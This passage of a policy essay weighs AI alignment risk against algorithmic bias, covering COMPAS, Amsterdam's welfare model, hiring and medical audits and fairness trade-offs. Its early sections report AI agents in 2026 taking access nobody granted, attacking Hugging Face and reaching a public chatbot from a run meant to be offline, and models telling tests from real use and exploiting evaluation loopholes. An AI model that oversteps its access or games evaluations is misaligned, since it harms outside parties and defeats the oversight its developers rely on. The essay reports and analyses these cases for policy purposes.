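The claim that failures would be irreversible is harder to support. People regained control in July when OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the main model, although this took more than a week. That favours LeCun's view that people can correct failures as they occur, at least at present levels of capability. Yampolskiy is concerned about systems that would be far better at avoiding correction, which nobody can test yet. The World Internet Conference says the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly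 from capability tests and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure.

### How long safeguards take

Public institutions move slowly. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026, nearly three years after the first international AI safety summit. Most countries had made progress in setting up institutions but were weaker at evaluating systems and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Sarma and colleagues add that research programmes take years to mature, and that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations wouldn't be ready in time.

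Companies can move faster after an incident. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the investigation that uncovered it began only on 19 July, prompted by a security alert. On 20 September another agent, meant to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's detection had improved a lot in two months, but the company still had not prevented an agent from crossing a boundary. Premise 4 is therefore more convincing for public institutions and reliable training than for monitoring.

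Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, is the best-known argument that society has more time. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They also argue that control doesn't depend on alignment alone, since engineers already manage other dangerous technologies with audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. An AI system would have to work reliably in less important tasks before anyone gave it power over something important. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure instead of organising policy around superintelligence.

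The July agents are a problem for this argument because they took access nobody had given them, and the main model was never intended for public release. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection against a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Some adoption is also fast. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and say AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But using a chatbot every week is very different from putting it in charge of something, and in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10 percent of people use AI.

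Other parts of the 2026 record support Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI says its existing monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on the July tests. Ordinary testing before release also stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from reaching the public. Their essay argues well against relying on better training alone, and for spending part of any alignment budget on monitoring and containment. It is less persuasive as a reason to delay work on the problem, since someone has to pay for those controls and make sure companies use them.

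### Acting before proof

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not even produce clear data, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

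Advocates of early action often reply that preparing too little would cost more than preparing too much. Suppose q is the probability that dangerous systems arrive soon, U is the net loss that preparation would prevent if they do, and O is the cost of preparing if they don't. Preparation is better on average when

qU > (1 − q)O, or q > O ÷ (O + U).

If U is 9 and O is 1 (invented numbers), a government should prepare whenever q is above 10 percent. It can therefore have good reason to prepare even if it believes dangerous systems will probably not arrive soon.

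Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against this argument. The downsides of preparing are easy to underestimate because many are invisible, such as the inventions that researchers never pursued. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, concentrate power by blocking open-source development, or hold back defensive AI tools. If these downsides raised O from 1 to 3, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent. Sarma and colleagues also object that people could use the asymmetry to justify almost any amount of spending, the same problem that very large losses cause in the break-even calculation.

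Their criticism applies mainly to expensive or restrictive measures. They accept the asymmetry for dangerous capabilities, judging that being caught unprepared would be substantially worse than building evaluation capacity too early. Evaluators and incident reporting would be useful even if progress slowed. If this lowered O to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent. The argument is therefore strong for building public expertise and much weaker for a long moratorium, which would have large downsides if the danger turned out to be remote.

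Some critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and could lead to rules that keep out smaller competitors. The second motive is plausible because compliance costs can favour large firms. It is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's description of the July incident as a "warning shot", since the company controlled much of the evidence. But the incident embarrassed OpenAI and delayed its research, and the company gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Some of the most important findings came from METR, Redwood Research and a government institute. A company's motives don't make the risk smaller, but they are a good reason to demand outside evidence and to check who would benefit from a proposed rule.

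### Equal attention and greater attention

The five-step argument is entirely about alignment, so even if every step is sound, it can't show how alignment ranks against bias without a further premise comparing the two. Bengio and colleagues' report can't supply that premise, because its 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out the previous edition's discussion of bias.

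The case for equal attention needs only a modest version of that premise. A government could give both problems comparable standing on its agenda, with expert staff and the power to demand information from companies, without giving them equal budgets. To justify this, it would have to believe that capable systems sometimes exceed their authority, that the resulting damage could plausibly become very large, and that some affordable measures would help. The 2026 record supports the first belief well and makes the second reasonable. Evidence for the third includes the monitoring that caught the September agent within minutes. These beliefs don't depend on predicting when human-level AI will arrive or assuming that AI systems will seek power, so someone who accepts all of Thorstad's criticisms could still support equal attention.

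Justifying greater attention requires much more. By the earlier break-even calculation, alignment's advantage in expected scale must exceed any advantage bias has in tractability. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at several percent could conclude that it does without expecting extinction. If the chance is far lower, the case requires a much larger loss, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and has to answer Thorstad's argument. In both cases, extra public effort would also have to reduce the risk enough to matter. The incidents of 2026 are good reason to raise estimates of how often AI agents will exceed their authority, but we cannot use them to calculate how often this would end in catastrophe or how much a government could reduce that chance.

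## The case for putting bias and other present harms first

People who would put bias first usually begin with harms that have already happened, so they don't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They tend to make four arguments together. The first is that present harms are certain. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, calls for concentrating on suffering that existing or soon-to-exist technology can cause, because researchers have already documented it. The second is that these harms fall on people with little power to avoid them, a theme of DAIR's reply to the pause letter. The third, made by human-rights organisations, is that governments already owe people equal treatment, a duty that Amnesty International and Access Now applied to machine learning in the Toronto Declaration of 2018. Fourth, both DAIR and Richards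 and colleagues point to remedies that are already available, which would make delay harder to excuse.

Someone could accept any of these arguments and reject the others, and they need different evidence.

### Two cases from before language models

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims staff should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and that the officials checking claims could not see why a score was high. The authority stopped paying parents it suspected of fraud. It often demanded back the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a small paperwork mistake, and many families fell deep into debt.

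A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 30,000 of them. The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

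The model was only part of the cause. Officials and courts read the law to mean that a small mistake could cost a family the whole benefit, and that rule had hurt parents before the authority adopted the model. Nobody knows how many of the families would have avoided harm if the model had not used nationality.

The other well-known case is the American health algorithm that used past spending to estimate need. Hospitals used its risk scores to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. At the score where the hospital automatically offered extra help, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

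The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and spending, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. New York regulators told the seller to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. But the study measured who would qualify for help, not how many people became sicker or died without it.

### What recent audits found

Both of those systems were simple compared with language models. Most of the evidence on language models comes from controlled tests. The largest medical audit gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different patient background. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary by Mount Sinai, the hospital system whose researchers ran the audit, reports that the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes and advised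 no further testing more often for patients with low incomes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

The models also recommended urgent care and invasive procedures more often for Black and homeless patients than for the comparison group. This is unexpected after Obermeyer's study, in which Black patients received too little help. But it is still a problem, because unnecessary procedures can injure people and cost money.

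Tests of newer models have found much smaller effects. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* examined 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. On a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better than men's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it 0.014 points worse. GPT-5.4 showed no difference between the sexes. Shifts this small are unlikely to change many treatments. A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, found no significant effect of race or gender on how urgently it told patients to seek care, although Medical Brief notes that the results could not rule out clinically important differences.

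The results of hiring audits conflict more sharply. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, and varied the wording of the job advertisement. When the wording stressed traits such as ambition and dominance, the models gave women lower recommendation scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Coded language that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. It also made models playing non-white job-seekers less likely to express interest in the job.

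Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no evidence of bias in five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests to judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, changing only the names to signal different races and genders. The models gave scores from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names before the correction. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points and could easily have been chance.

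The audits probably disagree partly because the downloadable models reacted mainly to explicit labels for a candidate's race or gender, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. The audits also used different models and job advertisements. Both results are weak evidence about an employer that uses another model with its own instructions.

A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several identical applications with different names, the models ranked them all equally and, when asked, usually described the exercise as a test of fairness or bias. So the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then called it a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and still showed no detectable racial bias. This makes the hiring result more convincing, but for loans and emergency care the ranking test was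 too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

### Why nobody can add up the harm

Rejected applicants often don't know that software assessed them, and outsiders can rarely see how much a score influenced the decision. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, which now faces discrimination claims. That figure doesn't show how many people the software has unfairly rejected.

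The human decisions that AI replaces are biased too. Gao and colleagues give a gap of 2.12 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.6 for human recruiters. If those gaps applied to 100,000 Black applicants, the applicants would lose about 2,120 callbacks with the model and about 1,600 with the recruiters, so replacing the recruiters would add about 520 lost callbacks. A model with no gap would instead prevent the loss of 1,600. These numbers are only illustrative, because the recruiters and the model judged different applications.

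A test result also doesn't measure how many people are harmed. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies, a far larger problem than any racial difference they could detect. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) objects that the test forced the system to choose from four options and did not let it ask questions, unlike a normal conversation. Even if the figure were right for real conversations, some patients would ignore the advice and go to hospital.

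Biased systems have therefore certainly harmed people, but the size of the yearly harm is very uncertain. The break-even example assumed that H, the harm from bias, was exactly 1 unit a year. A government could be wrong about H by a large factor, and a tool that is fairer than the people it replaces could even reduce bias overall.

### Whether catastrophe outweighs present harms

Even a large estimate of H may look small beside a catastrophe, but Richards and colleagues argue that a catastrophe can be too unlikely to deserve priority. They compare prioritising it anyway to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however improbable it is. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, partly because AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. People would have to automate all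 of this first, which would give them many chances to notice the danger and intervene. Richards and colleagues also point out that humanity spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, another unlikely catastrophe.

The comparison with asteroids is weak, because astronomers can use craters and the orbits of known objects to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth. Nobody has a similar record for AI. The argument about automation also applies mainly to extinction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't need to control mines or factories, and agents attacking a hospital wouldn't need to either. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI without superhuman intelligence could kill millions of people, for instance if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

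Their position is also more moderate than the comparison with Pascal suggests. They support some research on extinction risk but, because regulators have limited attention, object to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. Like the earlier objection to very large losses, their argument holds for tiny probabilities but not for an estimate of 1 percent a year.

### People who cannot avoid the system

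DAIR's reply listed groups it wanted to have a say in AI policy, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. It objected to leaving decisions to technology executives or to academics who depend on money from technology companies.

The Dutch parents had no other tax authority to go to, and families in debt could rarely afford a long legal fight. Job applicants are in a similar position because the employer chooses and pays for the screening tool. A company that sells coding agents has a strong commercial reason to stop them from cheating its customers, but a much weaker reason to protect applicants who will never buy anything from it. Public money might therefore achieve more on bias than on everyday misalignment, because companies would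 do less about bias on their own. This reasoning doesn't extend to the worst misalignment. Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's tests, and people harmed by an escaped agent could no more avoid it than a rejected applicant could avoid the screening tool.

Some of the audit results also fit DAIR's argument poorly. Several models in Gao and colleagues' study favoured Black applicants and women over white applicants and men. The disadvantaged applicants couldn't avoid the tool either, but they are not the groups DAIR had in mind.

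### What governments already owe

The duty of equal treatment covers these applicants too. Under the Toronto Declaration, governments must not discriminate through the systems they use, must protect people from discrimination by companies, and must ensure victims can get a remedy. A government therefore doesn't have to show that bias causes more suffering than misalignment before it acts. The Dutch case is an especially clear breach because the state itself used nationality to decide whom to suspect.

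If governments already have this duty, they may also have the laws they need. Existing law applies to some AI systems. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The regulator that fined the Dutch tax authority was also applying existing rules.

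But the Dutch constitution prohibited discrimination throughout the childcare scandal and did not prevent it. The original plaintiff sued Workday in 2023, and three years later the court had still not decided whether the software discriminated. A legal right is of little use to people who never find out that a system assessed them, or who can't get the data to compare their treatment with other people's. So the objection is much stronger against new prohibitions than against spending on inspectors, disclosure and help for claimants.

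### Remedies and better models

Richards and colleagues list the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and the World Economic Forum's recommendations on generative AI among their examples of available solutions. These documents may be useful, but publishing them does not show that anyone can fix a biased system.

The health algorithm is better evidence. Once the researchers knew that spending was a poor measure of need, they could change what the algorithm predicted and check the result. A hospital that knew about such a flaw and could correct it cheaply would have little excuse for waiting. Language models can be harder to correct. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the nine-model audit, reports that changing the instructions reduced bias in 67 percent of GPT-4o's cases but did not eliminate it.

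A government could still wait if it expected bias to fade as models became more capable. Results for OpenAI's models give some support for that expectation. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the company's 2023 model favoured white names, its 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no clear gap. Vohra and Ravikiran's results for newer models also suggest that simple reactions to names have become small.

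But the trend is not uniform. Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, favoured women by 5.8 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men by 1.92 points a year earlier. Even after better models appear, companies can also keep using older or smaller ones, often because they cost less.

Greater accuracy does not correct a badly chosen goal. A perfect predictor of medical spending would still underestimate the needs of patients on whom hospitals had spent too little. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit markets in which machine learning improved predictions but increased disparities between racial groups, because the gains from better prediction were uneven. Waiting for better models is therefore more reasonable for biased reactions to names than for the kind of bias Obermeyer and colleagues found.

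### How present harms could lead to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms can lead to catastrophe, which the argument so far has treated as a competing problem. In the usual scenario, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

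The process begins with separate AI systems causing local problems. These problems spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and worsen one another. As institutions become less able to correct mistakes, each new problem does more damage. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

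She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread around the world, but societies survived it, so it is poor evidence that such shocks would prevent recovery. She also considers the objection that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track, and answers that regulators need better monitoring and researchers need simulations. That research programme is sensible, but it has not yet shown how likely the scenario is.

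Her argument does more to weaken the division between present and extreme risks than to support putting bias first. She says that only some social risks could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Discrimination plays a small part in her example, through unfair profiling that deepens inequality. Cyberattacks, manipulation and economic disruption cause most of the damage, and safety researchers worry about several of these too. She recommends studying accumulating harms as seriously as failures of superintelligence, and combining monitoring in each sector with central oversight of advanced AI.

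The break-even formula can include this possibility. If a bias programme also reduced the yearly probability of catastrophe by a, it would prevent rH + aL units of harm instead of rH. In the earlier example, rH was 0.1 and L was 1,000, so a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would double the programme's value. But nobody has measured a, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate it. Anyone who relies on this effect to put bias first is multiplying a small, unknown probability by a very large loss, which is what Richards and colleagues criticise in arguments about extinction.

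## How far bias can be measured and reduced

People who call bias the easier problem often mean that engineers already know how to find and fix it. Engineers have had the most practice with narrow classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as high and low risk. Making a classifier fairer takes five steps: choose the groups to compare, choose a measure of fairness, collect data on outcomes, change the system, and check it again in use. Amsterdam took all five steps with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. The Lighthouse Reports investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's code and documents, and from tests that city staff ran on data the journalists could not see.

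### Choosing the groups

Leaving race or gender out of the data doesn't prevent bias, because other details can stand in for them. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them a legally protected characteristic. Its first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

Auditors also find only the gaps they look for, and developers fix only some of those. Lighthouse Reports obtained results by age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood, but the city corrected the model only for nationality. The correction worsened an existing disadvantage for full-time parents. Comparing groups defined by every combination of characteristics, such as older non-Dutch women, would catch more of these problems. But each group would contain fewer people, so real differences would be harder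 to tell from chance.

### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure is equal selection rates, which means that the system flags the same share of each group.

The equal error rates criterion also depends on what people actually did. It requires every group to have the same false-positive rate (the share of people who did nothing wrong but whom the system flags) and the same false-negative rate (the share of people who did something wrong but whom the system misses).

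Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same likelihood in every group. If a score of 7 means a 60 percent chance of reoffending for white defendants, it must mean 60 percent for Black defendants too. For a system that either flags people or doesn't, calibration requires every group to have the same positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly.

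The first version of Smart Check did badly on all of these, but not always against the same group:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

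A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts and parole officers use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used data from Broward County, Florida, to report that one such program, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. It explained its calculations in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as high risk. Among those who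 did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the right test was calibration, which COMPAS passed. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed out that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. COMPAS had failed a different test of fairness, and Chouldechova proved that it could not have passed both.

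Her proof uses only one equation. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who will reoffend, FNR is the false-negative rate, FPR is the false-positive rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The group has pN reoffenders, and the system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them.
2. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV others. The number of wrongly flagged people is therefore pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
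3. FPR is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a system for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, a base rate of 50 percent. The system correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 others, a false-positive rate of 30 percent. In the second group, 250 people reoffend, a base rate of 25 percent. The system correctly flags 175 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the 750 others, a false-positive rate of 10 percent. A person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although 70 percent of flagged people reoffend in both groups.

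The fairness criteria can all be met only if base rates are equal between groups or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a closely related result at about the same time in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017) calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, instead of 28 percent, to close the gap in false positives while keeping positive predictive value (PPV) equal. The alternative is to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race, and she thinks this may be better in some cases.

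Either choice has a drawback, and the equation can't show which is worse. If a high score always added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. With separate cut-offs, two defendants with the same score could get different sentences because of their race.

### How much room there is for a compromise

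The proof is about exact equality, and few organisations need that. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what happens if people accept small differences. Let d be the difference in base rates between two groups and γ the largest acceptable difference in false-positive rate, false-negative rate and overall accuracy. The share of all possible combinations of the two error rates that can satisfy all three limits is

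4γ ÷ d − 4γ² ÷ d².

With γ at 5 percentage points, all of the combinations remain possible when base rates differ by 10 points, 75 percent when they differ by 20, and 44 percent when they differ by 40. Many of these combinations belong to models too inaccurate to use. But when Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with PPV, they still found many solutions, including accurate ones, for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points.

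They also looked for fair selections in real data on school tests, loans, employment and health. The main results cover 16 pairings of a prediction task with a characteristic such as sex or race. In 8 of them, a selection that was approximately fair on all three measures existed no matter how many people the organisation wanted to select. In 6 it existed only for some numbers, and in 2 it never did. One of those 2 used results from a Ukrainian language test where the base rates for boys and girls differed by only 6.4 points, so a small difference in base rates does not guarantee that a fair selection exists.

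This is good evidence that the impossibility result is less restrictive than it looks, but weaker evidence about what developers can build, because Bell and colleagues' program searched for fair selections using the true outcomes, which a real model has to predict. Bell and colleagues also show that base rates differ at least as much between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, as between races or sexes alone.

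Better prediction would help too. If PPV in the worked example rose from 0.7 to 0.9 in both groups, the false-positive rates would fall to 7.8 and 2.6 percent, and the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 5.

### Collecting outcome data

All of these calculations assume accurate records of what people did. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data include only the reoffenders whom the police caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, both the base rates and the error rates will be misleading.

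Simple data errors can also distort measurements of bias. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorted the positive predictive value but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the figures people used to defend COMPAS are less reliable.

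In Amsterdam, the training data came from past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had labelled cases subjectively. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged about 7 percent of welfare recipients in their ordinary work. Employers have an even harder problem, because they never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. This step may be the weakest of the five, since no adjustment to a model can recover outcomes that nobody recorded.

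### Changing the system

Developers can intervene to reduce bias at three points. Before training, they can change the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the methods, notes that this works with almost any model but often gives no strong guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost. During training, they can optimise the model for both fairness and accuracy, which the overview describes as the best way to balance the two. After training, they can adjust the model's scores or cut-offs, which avoids having to retrain it.

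The comparisons favour adjusting a model's outputs after training more strongly than the overview does. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which covers more than 11,000 trained models and 11 tasks, adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model achieved every one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also found that decision rules applied after training did better than a method that trained for fairness, though on only one dataset. *BiasGuard* (2025), which presents a tool for classifiers already in use, reports a 31 percent improvement in a measure of unequal error rates, with a loss of only 0.09 percent in accuracy.

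However, even when reducing bias makes results only slightly worse on average, some groups can lose much more than others. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 tasks involving income, crime, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. Depending on the method, the share of disadvantaged people who received the favourable outcome rose by a large amount in 37.5 to 84.4 percent of tasks, while the share of advantaged people who received it fell by a large amount in 31.3 to 62.5 percent. In earlier research on images and text, some methods achieved equality by making results worse for everyone.

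Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This preserved the gains without taking anything from the other group, and it selected only about one percentage point more people than applying the method to everyone. A bank might accept a few more borrowers, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire more people, because each extra person hired from one group takes a place from someone else. The method also treats people differently according to their group, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

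### Checking again in use

Amsterdam adjusted its training data by giving more weight to applicants with Western nationality and less to those with non-Western nationality among the cases worth investigating, and doing the opposite for the remaining cases. In testing, this removed almost all of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. The city listed equal treatment among the advantages of the planned pilot in the Dutch register of government algorithms.

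When the pilot ran on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. Lighthouse Reports thinks a cut-off set too low could explain the extra investigations, but found the reversal harder to explain. The city announced in November that it would shelve the project.

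Amsterdam's case could be called a success for measurement, since the city found the problem and stopped. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Even so, Amsterdam's correction did not hold through three months of use, although the city had spent years on a fairly simple model with 15 inputs. A single test before release is therefore not enough. Companies that use language models would also have to repeat their tests whenever the model changes, since the hiring gap that Gao and colleagues measured differed in size and direction between models.

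### Why language models are harder to measure

A classifier makes one decision about each person, so auditors can measure bias by counting the decisions and the errors. Bias is harder to measure in open-ended text, such as a bedtime story written by a chatbot. There is no correct story to compare it with, the model may write a different one next time, and the bias might lie in which characters become doctors or in what the story leaves out. Auditors can still count decisions and errors when an employer uses a language model to answer yes or no about applicants, but those counts don't cover the rest of what the model writes.

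Researchers often measure bias by the probabilities a model assigns to text rather than by the answers it gives. StereoSet, a common test, gives a model the start of a short text about, for example, a Hispanic neighbour. One continuation says he speaks no English, and another says he went to college and teaches. The test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype, and 50 percent counts as unbiased. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) objects that users read a model's answers, not its probabilities, and compares eight methods of reducing bias by testing the answers.

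*Bias in Language Models* (2024) supports their objection. It compared three standard tests of gender bias with realistic tasks, in which seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. The model that looked least biased on a standard test was also the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict, so a company that chose its model by such a test could do no better than if it had chosen at random.

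### Side effects of reducing bias

Reducing one bias can also increase others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten small models. Each method targeted race, gender, religion or profession in turn, making 160 experiments. They combined fairness with the ability to tell a sensible continuation from an irrelevant one:

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50,

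where L is the percentage of cases in which the model preferred a sensible continuation, and S is the percentage in which it preferred the stereotype. Suppose a model starts with L at 90 and S at 60, for a score of 72. If a correction brings S to a perfect 50 but L falls to 70, the score falls to 70. The model has become fairer and less useful.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6 percent of experiments, and it got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of the checks on other biases. The most successful method, which edits part of the model, reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5 percent of its runs, but its effects varied widely. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced them in 45 percent. These results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and Chand and colleagues found that smaller models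 generally lost more coherence. The results also rely on StereoSet, which has the weakness that Xu and colleagues describe.

### From simple tests to realistic hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on yes-or-no hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. They then kept the same instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. For Mistral Small 24B, a downloadable model, the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

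The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta's culture. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought them back. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias, because none of the explanations that the researchers checked mentioned race or gender.

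Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found a direction associated with race by taking the difference between the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and found one for gender in the same way. While the model assessed candidates, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought every gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which ordinary anonymisation would probably miss.

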